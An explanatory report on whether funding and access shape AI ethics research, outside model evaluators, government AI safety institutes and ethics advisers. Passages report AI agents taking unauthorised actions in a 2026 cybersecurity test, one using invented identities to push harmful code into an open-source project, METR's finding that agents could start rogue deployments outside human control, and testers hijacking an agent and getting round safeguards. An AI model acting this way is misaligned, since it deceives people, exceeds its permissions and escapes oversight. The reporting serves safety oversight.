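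Christoph Lütge, the business ethics professor who led the institute, defended Facebook's funding in Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* (2019). He said a written agreement left the institute "entirely free" to choose its research. Its advisory board would have no Facebook employees, and it was looking for other backers. It would spend the money on temporary doctoral and postdoctoral researchers instead of permanent professors, so it would be under less pressure to please Facebook and keep the funding.

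Temporary posts protect the institute more than the people who hold them. A young researcher whose contract is about to end needs another job, and technology companies are obvious employers. The word "initial" also left open the possibility of another grant, which the funder could decline to give even if it couldn't direct the research.

Verena Osgyan, a Green member of Bavaria's parliament, asked the state government what the contract said. The science ministry replied in July 2019 that it did not have the text, according to the Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019* (2019). It nevertheless said that any influence by Facebook was impossible. The ministry may have been right, but it was relying on what the university had told it.

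Lütge saw nothing wrong with Facebook improving its reputation if the research also made algorithms fairer or safer. He said the company could not just hand over the money and ignore the results, but the terms he described gave him no way to prevent that.

Researchers at other universities report more difficult experiences with donors. Joan Donovan, who studied online misinformation at Harvard's Kennedy School, alleges that the school's leaders worked to diminish her team to protect donors with ties to Facebook's owner, Meta. In a legal disclosure setting out her case, Whistleblower Aid (2023) says the school acted against her in July 2023, although she had a contract until the end of 2024. Harvard has denied that donors interfered.

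She describes an administrator anticipating a donor's displeasure, which the funding studies can't detect. Many administrators could be in that position. Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group, counts hundreds of millions of dollars in gifts from Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to more than 100 US colleges. A large gift is a reason for a university to give way, but it doesn't show that the university did so.

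### Why Access Now left the Partnership on AI

Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, Amazon and others founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to study AI's effects on society and agree on good practice. They invited universities and campaign groups to join. Access Now, a human rights organisation, wrote in *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that it hoped membership would help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms".

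Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI on October 13, 2020, after about a year. In its letter, it said that the role of campaign groups was shrinking, and that it had not found that the partnership changed its member companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult such groups regularly. Abdalla and Abdalla quote another complaint, that no non-profit had any power in the partnership and that their presence mainly made it look legitimate.

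Access Now also resigned because it wanted a ban on face recognition, and the partnership had published an educational guide to the technology without taking a position on its use, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI*. The partnership's members included both companies that sold face recognition and groups that wanted to ban it, so they were unlikely to agree on a position, whoever funded the partnership.

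That makes the resignation only moderate evidence about the influence of money. A government-funded forum of companies and their critics might have produced the same cautious guide. Access Now was in a better position to judge whether companies listened, because it had attended for a year. But it saw only its own part of the work, and a company might have changed something without telling the group that had asked for the change.

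### Evaluators that need the companies they test

METR has tried harder than most evaluators to avoid depending on AI companies for money. It says its funding comes mainly from donations and that it can't accept any from employees of frontier AI companies. But it uses a significant amount of free access to these companies' models, for evaluations and other work.

The companies influence METR mainly by controlling its access to information. When METR ran its early tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, it worked under confidentiality agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says those tests should not be called audits, because nobody had formally expected the results to inform the companies' decisions to release the models, and METR lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

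The terms had improved by early 2026, when METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape human control. The process and its limits appear in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026):

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and confidential information about how it used and monitored them.
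2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. The company decided which confidential information METR could publish.
4. METR wrote a public report on all four and sent them a draft a week before publication. They could comment but had no right to approve it.

Companies could also leave the exercise silently until they approved the release of their information. If a fifth company had taken part, disliked its private report and dropped out, the public would not know. The public report might then look reassuring only because the worst results were missing.

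METR is unusually open about how the need for good relations with companies affected its judgement. It offered the silent exit partly to protect those relations, and it set a fairly high bar for objecting when companies wanted material removed. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out poorly supported claims is good practice only if the same standard applies to flattering ones.

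METR still published the uncomfortable conclusion that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, though not one that would be hard to shut down. METR stands by its conclusions and says the information it removed did not matter to them except where noted in the report, but readers can't check that. They also can't fully examine METR's dealings with companies, because its confidentiality rules cover "lab relationships" and funding, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026).

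Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, generally charges companies a market rate. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result and takes no grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company stay out of that company's evaluation.

Those rules remove the crudest incentive, but a company can still hire a different evaluator next time. Apollo Research (2026) also announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation with a separate team to build safety products, starting with a system for monitoring AI agents. An evaluator that sells a monitoring product could gain by making agents look dangerous, whereas people usually worry that evaluators will understate the danger.

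Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, takes both donations and paid work. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists projects for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. One was FrontierMath, a mathematics test that Epoch AI developed with OpenAI and that is used to evaluate OpenAI's own models. When choosing partners, Epoch AI considers whether it will have full editorial independence over what it publishes. It also invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor shares.

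| | Money from AI companies | Other dependence | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | None | Access to models and internal information | No donations from employees of frontier AI companies |
| Apollo Research | Fees at market rates | Repeat business | No fees that depend on the result |
| Epoch AI | Fees for particular projects | One very large donor | A preference for editorial independence |

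Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given Epoch AI about $47.8 million since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The $47.8 million is roughly 96% of the total donations for which Epoch AI gives an amount. The grantmaker also gave Apollo Research $2,178,700 in a single grant, according to Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support*.

Philanthropic funders can also have ties to AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, who gave Epoch AI $600,000 in January 2025, was an early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and has since left, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a shareholder in the company. Coefficient Giving forbids its staff to trade in companies on a restricted list, but that rule doesn't cover what a donor already owns.

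A donor with Anthropic shares could lose money if an evaluator's findings led to a long pause. None of these donors is known to have asked for a softer report, and some probably fund evaluators because they worry about AI. The greater risk may be that a group with one dominant donor avoids questions that would embarrass that donor.

### What drug trials suggest

Medicine has the best measurements of how sponsors affect research. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, examined 48 papers that compared drug and device studies by sponsor. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* summarises Cochrane's finding that industry-sponsored studies more often found that a treatment worked, less often found harm, and more often concluded that the treatment was beneficial.

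A later study of 409 clinical trials with industry money, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, gives an idea of the size of such effects. The results favoured industry's product in 279 of the 303 trials (92%) funded only by industry, and in 85 of the 106 (80%) that also had other funders.

The study expresses this as an odds ratio. The odds of a favourable result were 279 to 24, or about 11.6, when industry was the only funder, and 85 to 21, or about 4.0, when funding was shared. The ratio of the two is 2.9. The percentages differ by only 12 points, so favourable results were not 2.9 times as common when industry was the only funder. Every trial in the comparison had some industry money, so the ratio doesn't show what happens without it.

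The effect doesn't appear everywhere. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* found no significant link between funding and conclusions in 67 trials of ingredients added to infant formula. Conclusions were positive in 32 of 40 industry-funded trials (80%) and 7 of 11 trials with other declared funders (64%). With only 11 trials in the smaller group, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

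Disclosing the sponsor's name may not help readers much either. Of 95 trials of cholesterol-lowering drugs that declared industry funding, only 20 disclosed the sponsor's role, according to *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*. In 19 of those 20, the sponsor took part, for example by supplying the drug, analysing the data or helping to write the paper.

These findings apply best to evaluators whom companies pay to test their models, because they too are judging the sponsor's own product. They apply less well to a university ethics institute, which may never study its funder's products. Reviewers can also compare hundreds of drug trials because many of them address nearly the same question. The 75 system cards contained only about 166 outside evaluations, on many different subjects, and the companies chose which ones to cite.

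Drug companies may also get favourable results partly because they pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work. So medicine gives a good reason to suspect company-funded evaluations of AI, but nobody can use its odds ratios to work out how much to discount those evaluations.

### What company money buys, and what refusing it costs

Defenders of company funding say it pays for work nobody else would support. That argument looks weak for AI research in general, since Gnewuch and Ruas found that public and non-profit funders supported 51% of conference papers and companies 10%. It is stronger for work that requires a company's unreleased models or a lot of computing power, which public grants rarely cover.

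Another reply is that dependent researchers have published findings that companies would not have chosen. Examples include METR's conclusion about rogue deployments and the partly sceptical review of Mythos Preview by Epoch AI, which had done paid work for Anthropic. These cases show that dependence doesn't always silence researchers, but how often it does is unknown, because nobody can count the findings they left out.

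Companies seem to think funding matters when it comes from a rival. Abdalla and Abdalla note that Google questioned a campaign group's critical work because Oracle, a competitor, had funded the group.

The argument from access is the hardest to answer. An outsider can study a chatbot that is on sale, but needs a company's cooperation to examine its unreleased models or internal monitoring. Even with cooperation, access is usually limited. Most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a small group of specialised evaluators and a few developers that take part voluntarily. An evaluator that offends one of those developers has few others to work with.

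Refusing AI companies' money doesn't remove that problem, and it creates others. Elizabeth Barnes, who leads METR, wrote that judging companies' safety arguments requires people who could otherwise work at those companies. METR therefore has to compete with them for staff while paying salaries from donations.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry's effects on society, has not accepted money from corporate donors since mid-2022, according to its website as quoted by Longterm Wiki. Refusing corporate money is easier for an institute that criticises public conduct and policy than for one that needs to test unreleased models.

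Evaluators have also tried to agree on common terms, so that a company can't pick whoever demands the least. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), they have proposed minimum conditions on access to models, whether pay can depend on results, and when evaluators should step aside. These could help if most evaluators follow them, but a company can still use its own staff instead. Government testers don't need company fees, but they too usually need the company's permission to test its models.

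### Has any of this changed a product?

The public record contains no clear case in which findings from the Munich institute or the Partnership on AI led a company to change or drop a product. Access Now's letter suggests that the partnership had little effect on its members. The Munich institute's effect is harder to judge, because its researchers could share ideas with Facebook privately, which might leave no public record.

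METR has had more visible effects, mostly on companies' rules and tests. It developed an early version of the idea that developers should choose safeguards according to what their models can do, and it says many developers have since adopted policies based on this idea. OpenAI followed a rule of this kind when it delayed Astra in August 2026. METR's work may have contributed to that costly delay, but only indirectly, and OpenAI's own staff wrote the rule and ran the tests. Companies can also abandon commitments made under such policies, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause.

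METR also gave OpenAI recommendations on how it had tested the dangers of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. METR records that OpenAI followed up about its experiments, but there is no sign that this changed or delayed the model.

The rogue deployment assessment might have been a better test. METR examined the companies in February and March and gave each a private report. But OpenAI and Anthropic paused training only after the summer's incidents. Either company may have fixed weaknesses after reading its report, and may even have avoided worse incidents that way. METR tentatively plans a similar assessment for late 2026, which could record what the companies fixed and when, if they let METR publish that.

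## Have government AI safety institutes changed what companies do?

Government testers can use classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that a non-profit like METR lacks. Testers in Britain and the United States have found ways round the safeguards on several well-known models, and the developers have fixed many of the weaknesses. There is no public record of either country's institute stopping a release.

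### The British and American institutes

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute (AISI) at an international summit in November 2023. Its first chair, Ian Hogarth, recalled in a post for AISI that the responsible department had employed only one AI researcher in June 2023. By February 2024 the institute had two dozen, according to AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*.

The UK government wanted its AI safety institute to give policymakers the technical knowledge to regulate AI well. The institute can't regulate companies, which remain responsible for the safety of their own models.

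The US Commerce Department set up a similar institute in the same month, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement. In August 2024 the institute signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, and planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, according to NIST.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Name in 2023 | AI Safety Institute | US AI Safety Institute |
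| Name from 2025 | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| Name in late 2026 | AI Security Institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |
| Yearly budget | About $80 million | $10 million |

Britain renamed its AI safety institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious security risks, such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The Trump administration removed "safety" from the American institute's name that June. Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard, saw the emphasis shift from safety to secure innovation. He found the commerce secretary's explanation somewhat contradictory, because the centre was to uphold national security standards that would not limit innovators. MacKenzie stressed in *Commerce Transforms Center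 for AI Standards and Innovation* that the core mission would continue. Testing continued under the new names, and the best evidence that the institutes influence companies comes from the summer of 2025.

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the American centre must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This duty fits awkwardly with testing, because the centre examines the models of companies whose interests it represents abroad.

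The American centre is also much weaker as an organisation. Its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since.

### How a test before release works

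The details vary, but a test usually goes through these steps:

1. The company and the institute sign an agreement on access and confidentiality. In May 2026 the American centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.
2. The company gives the testers access to the model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that they can see what it can do when it doesn't refuse. The company may also share internal documents and tools.
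3. The testers measure dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and try to get round the safeguards. Outside testers usually have limited time for this.
4. The testers report their findings to the company. The institute may publish some of them later.
5. The company decides whether to fix the weaknesses, delay the model or release it as it is.

Neither institute has a vote in the last step, and in late 2026 companies in both countries still take part by choice. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, covering models whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence. The Next Web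 reported that an earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. The White House Accord, under which companies are to hire outside auditors, is also voluntary.

The American arrangements are difficult to judge because the administration has kept them secret. It completed the voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In early November it declined to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

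Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency, the electronic intelligence service, decides which models the framework covers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the threshold and judges models against it, so no outsider can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money, assess the models first.

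### Weaknesses that companies fixed

In July 2025 the American centre tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites on a person's behalf. The testers had early access and then attacked the released version. They found two previously unknown security flaws, which they at first thought no attacker could use, but then combined them with a way of hijacking the AI. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let a skilled attacker take over the agent's session and pose as the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

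OpenAI had tested the product and released it with the flaws still in it, so the centre very probably caused the fix. Someone else, perhaps a criminal, might have found the flaws later. But the fix required little of OpenAI, and the product stayed on sale.

The British institute worked with OpenAI for longer, on safeguards against the misuse of biology. Its testers began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI let them see unreleased safeguards, internal policies and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. It also switched off the system that bans abusive accounts so the testers could keep testing. The two teams met about once a week.

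The British testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. In response to some of them, OpenAI changed its products, corrected how it enforced its rules, or retrained the software that detects misuse. By OpenAI's account, the institute concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of the testing, finding an attack that worked on every type of forbidden request took sophisticated methods and set off many alerts.

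Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of the filters that screen users' requests and its models' answers, including those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers found weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that one discovery led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing a single flaw. That was probably a bigger job than the one-day repair at OpenAI, though Anthropic doesn't give the cost or mention delaying a model.

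The institutes' accounts largely match the companies'. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* refers readers to the companies' posts for details and adds that the access they gave helped the work. NIST describes "concrete security improvements" from its centre's work. Both the companies and the institutes have reason to report success, since the companies want to look careful and the institutes have budgets to defend. But a company has no obvious reason to invent a serious flaw in its own product.

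The institute's testers found some flaws in products that were already on sale. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, was therefore only partly right to say in a UK government announcement that the institute works with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before people use the systems widely.

### The accident of 2026

The most expensive change to follow an institute's test began when AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cybersecurity test. AISI disclosed the incident in August 2026. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and that 17 of the actions involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a genuine open-source project, using invented identities to persuade the person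 in charge to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, so the incident was partly due to its own inadequate precautions. Anthropic acknowledged that failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour had contributed. It paused some outside cybersecurity tests and tightened its monitoring. This was also one of the two incidents that preceded Anthropic's training pause.

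The British test may therefore have contributed to a costly pause, although there is no sign that the institute asked for one. Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5.1, also behaved better in the company's simulations, taking severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautions that the simulations don't predict behaviour in real use. The company had also reported its own security incidents that summer, so the British findings were not its only reason to improve the model.

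### Late reports and missing models

A bad result doesn't necessarily delay a release. In 2024 both institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Publicly available tricks defeated its safeguards in most cases, according to the Center for AI Policy. Anthropic released the model that October, and the institutes published their report about four weeks later. Other companies' models had similar weaknesses, which would have made it harder to argue for holding this one back.

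In its first two years, the British institute published little about particular models. Raconteur counted two detailed evaluations, plus tests of 22 unnamed models. The testers got past the safeguards of all 22, but without the names, a business choosing between models could not tell which was most vulnerable.

The institute has since named more models, especially in its work on hacking. On September 28, 2026, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain more often than OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI had released Astra 25 days earlier. In OpenAI's own simulation, Astra never attacked the surrounding security systems. Both results could be correct, because the simulations tested different behaviour, but customers who read only OpenAI's safety report would have had too favourable a view of the model's safety.

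The American centre has become more secretive. Members of Congress began asking in August why it had stopped publishing its safety reports. Two of its last public assessments, from that summer, covered the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so the centre didn't need the developer's permission to test it.

Critics worry that politics will influence the centre's findings. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). ABC News reports fears that officials could then alter or play down results to help the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

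In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI safety institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Cabinet Office said the institute was still working closely with the company.

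Anthropic's reason is unclear. It had limited Mythos 5.1 to selected US organisations, but it had limited Mythos 5 in the same way and still let the British institute test it. The accident seems a more likely explanation, because Anthropic had just paused some outside tests over it and the institute was still improving its own security in October. The institute could also suspect retaliation, since it had just published embarrassing findings, but no evidence of that has come out.

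Later in September, reports emerged that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would give the institute their new models, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). If OpenAI did cut off access, it did not do so for long. On December 2 the institute announced that two OpenAI models had completed its hardest cybersecurity test, a simulated company network, according to AFP's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

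The institutes may have prevented some releases without outsiders knowing. By May 2026 the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased. A company may have shelved one of those models because of a bad result. But companies also build many models they never intend to sell, so an evaluation is not necessarily the reason a model stays unreleased.

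The US government has interrupted a model's availability by other means. In June 2026, it imposed export controls after someone found a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards. The model and its restricted version, Mythos 5, were back by July 1 with a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to build the filter quickly. It isn't clear whether the American centre had any part in the government's decision.

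### Institutes in other countries

By November 2024, ten such institutes had joined an international network, according to AISI. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name too, and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The international network of AI safety institutes has mainly produced shared methods. In July 2025 its members published a joint exercise in testing AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity threats. They met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on common practices for evaluating models. Britain has also signed separate agreements with countries including Australia and Germany. It coordinated the first international scientific report on AI safety, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired.

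No company is publicly known to have changed a product because of the network. Shared methods could still help indirectly, because a developer would find it harder to dismiss a result that several countries had reached in the same way. The network could also help an institute that has lost access learn from a partner that still has it, though confidentiality agreements with the companies may prevent the partner from sharing what it finds.

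### Goodwill or legal power?

An institute without legal power has to keep companies willing to take part. AISI says that developers continue to work with it because its tests are rigorous and address real risks. Developers also get free help from national security experts. OpenAI has asked for a stronger American centre to lead federal testing, as part of a single set of national safety rules (OpenAI). One federal tester would be easier for the company to deal with than different requirements in every state.

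The access that British testers had in 2025 is the best argument for relying on companies' goodwill. A regulator could order a company to hand over a model, but would find it harder to order engineers to explain their safeguards every week and build special versions for testing. Company lawyers might insist on seeing every question first. However, an institute that depends on goodwill has a reason to keep quiet.

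Suppose an institute expects to test 10 more models from a company and to get 5 weaknesses fixed in each, or 50 in all. It also knows of 15 weaknesses that the company will fix only if the institute publishes a harsh report. If publishing carries a 40% chance that the company will refuse all further tests, the institute can expect 15 fixes now and 30 later (60% of 50). That total of 45 is lower than the 50 it can expect if it stays silent.

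With a legal right to test every model, the institute could publish without losing access. It would get 65 fixes if the company's engineers stayed as helpful as before. If they did only what the law required, the testers might find 3 weaknesses in each model instead of 5, and the total would be 45 again. On these numbers, a legal right to test would lead to more fixes than staying silent only if reluctant cooperation produced more than 3.5 fixes per model. A real regulator could also delay a dangerous release, which isn't counted here.

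The institutes also depend on the companies for staff. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, later went to work for Anthropic. Testers who have built AI models know where to look for weaknesses. But those who hope to return to the companies face the same temptation to go easy on them as a trustee who wants a job at Anthropic, although companies also value people who are good at finding flaws.

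Rules on conflicts of interest can reduce that risk, but they also keep scarce experts out of some work. Paul Christiano, for example, cannot help the American centre with model evaluations because he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He will be hard to replace because the centre has $10 million a year.

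## Do ethics advisers change what governments do?

Governments also appoint outsiders to advise them on their own use of AI or on the laws they are drafting. Unlike government institutes that test companies' models, these advisers don't need a company's permission, but they do need officials to give them information and listen to them. The most detailed evidence that such advisers can change what governments do comes from a police force in central England. A European expert group had much larger ambitions. Some of its ideas became law more than five years later, but it is hard to say how much the group contributed to that.

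### Europe's red lines

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, appointed a High-Level Expert Group in 2018 to advise on its AI strategy. The Commission says the group's main tasks in its first year were to write ethics guidelines and then recommend policies and investments.

Two members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, draws on interviews with members. It reports that, after several workshops, the two proposed red lines that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by face recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Industry members then pushed to remove the term "red lines" throughout the document, according to the same account. The final guidelines,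 published in April 2019, referred instead to "tensions" between principles, which organisations should weigh and document.

Of the 52 members of the EU's AI ethics group, 23 worked for companies and three for industry associations. Only four were experts in ethics. According to *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, the Commission refused to release the members' declarations of independence, saying they contained personal data.

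Metzinger called the process ethics washing because, in his view, a long debate about ethics postpones binding laws. In slides for the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) complained that the guidelines no longer had non-negotiable red lines, but he thought they were better than anything the United States or China had produced. In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called them a compromise "of which I am not proud" but also the best in the world.

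Ursula Pachl, who represented consumer organisations, blamed the deletion on Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the industry association DIGITALEUROPE. Bonefeld-Dahl would not comment on this to Klöver and Fanta. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), she called the result a breakthrough and praised the members' varied backgrounds.

Some of the pressure for deletions came from academics rather than industry. Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to leave if the guidelines kept a section on long-term risks, such as AI that becomes conscious or escapes human control. The section shrank to a footnote.

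Some of the red lines returned within three months. In June 2019 the same group recommended a ban on the mass scoring of individuals, according to ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*. It also asked governments to avoid disproportionate mass surveillance and to require AI systems to disclose that they are not human, as Inside Privacy's *Two new developments from the EU high level working group on AI* reports. Access Now, which had a seat in the group, welcomed the proposed ban on scoring but complained in *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* that the recommendations mainly aimed to get AI into use as quickly as possible.

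The Commission did not immediately take up the advice. After it published a policy paper in February 2020, some of the group's members asked why it had mostly ignored their detailed proposals. Two of the group's ethicists wrote in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background) that the policy paper made some strong points, but far fewer than they would have liked.

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its bans have applied since February 2, 2025, according to IDPC's *European Commission releases analysis of stakeholder feedback on AI definitions* (2025).

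| Red line drafted for the guidelines | What the AI Act does |
|---|---|
| Scoring citizens | Bans scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment |
| Automatic identification by face recognition | Bans live use by police in public places, with exceptions |
| AI that conceals what it is | Requires chatbots to tell people they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious |
| Research on autonomous weapons | Nothing, because the Act excludes military uses |

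The group clearly influenced the Act's language. The preamble cites the 2019 guidelines and lists their seven principles. The Act also sets stricter rules for riskier uses, and Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence* reports that the group had advocated governing AI by risk.

It is less clear that the group caused the bans. Campaigners were demanding them separately, and Access Now urged the Commission to set red lines after the guidelines had left them out. The European Parliament and the member states then negotiated the text for more than two years, and the bans changed. The Commission's draft banned scoring only by or for public authorities, while the final law also covers companies. Without the group, the EU would probably still have banned some kinds of scoring, though perhaps in a law with a different structure.

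Metzinger had a point about delay. The group stopped discussing laws in November 2018 because it feared it would not finish the guidelines in time. A ban on scoring began to apply five years and seven months after the group recommended it in June 2019.

### The list New York never gave its advisers

A more basic problem for New York City's task force on automated decisions was that it didn't know what it was supposed to assess. The city set it up in May 2018 under a local law, with members from city agencies and outside organisations, to recommend how the city should handle software that makes decisions about residents or helps officials make them. The law did not require the city to follow the recommendations, as the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) noted at the start of its report.

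Task force members repeatedly asked for a list of the automated decision systems that city agencies used. Officials from the mayor's office, who helped chair the task force, said compiling one would be too exhaustive, according to an article reposted by Low (2019). The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2019) reported that members later confirmed under questioning that they still had no list. They were also still struggling to agree on what counted as an automated decision system.

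In its November 2019 report, the task force acknowledged that it had "faced challenges" in balancing openness against the protection of "proprietary and other sensitive types of City information", according to Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019). A city spokesperson told MuckRock that the members had reviewed specific examples in transport, policing, education and emergency management. These examples could have helped them write general principles, but not find out which agency had the most worrying software.

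The city acted on the report but committed little to doing so. Mayor Bill de Blasio created the post of Algorithms Management and Policy Officer, and a councillor introduced a bill to make each department list its systems every year, according to MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*. The new officer had no budget yet and no guarantee of getting a complete list of systems, according to Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Automated Decision System Task Force* (2019).

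The city later published a list of systems, as the law required, but critics found it badly incomplete. According to the New York Daily News' *The software behind the curtain*, the missing systems included software used to decide how closely the justice system supervises a child.

No city agency is known to have changed or dropped a system because of the task force. Its most useful effect may have been to show people what the city was withholding. The AI Now Institute (2019) published a critical "shadow report", which more than 20 legal and civil rights organisations endorsed. They asked the city council to require more openness when agencies buy such software, because a city can't disclose how a system works if its contract with the supplier forbids it.

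### A police committee with public minutes

West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham and the surrounding area, has a Data Analytics Lab that builds tools to predict crime or search police records. In 2019 the elected police and crime commissioner, who oversees the force, set up a data ethics committee to advise him and the chief constable on the lab's projects. Its members are volunteers with expertise in subjects such as statistics, law and human rights.

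The West Midlands Police Data Ethics Committee can advise the force to approve, change or reject a project, or it can ask for more information. It has no budget or powers of its own. But it publishes most of its papers and minutes, and the chief constable and commissioner have promised to respond publicly if they disagree with its advice, according to the committee's *‘A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation’: Response to Consultation* (2023).

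The committee's terms of reference also let the police skip a review if a system is "purely operational", urgent or aimed at extremely serious crime, Kayser-Bril reports in *An English police force created its own ethics committee*.

Two evaluations describe what the committee has done. *A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI* (Oswald, 2022) covers 18 projects that the committee reviewed between April 2019 and September 2020. The lab submitted 13 of them, a national police data project submitted four, and the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, submitted one. *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 people and the minutes of 19 of the committee's first 20 meetings. Marion Oswald chairs the committee, so neither evaluation is independent,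 although both include unflattering findings.

Both sources document individual cases, but neither gives a total for projects changed or dropped, because nobody kept a systematic public record of whether the police followed the committee's advice. The *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25*, published under the committee's new name, adds more cases.

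| Project | Committee's response | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting who would commit serious violence | Advised against it | The national project shelved it, partly because of the committee |
| Predicting which offenders would commit more harmful crimes | Objected to the use of stop-and-search records | The lab removed searches that had found nothing |
| Predicting violence from reports of community tension | Had no need to advise | The lab had already dropped it because it did not work |
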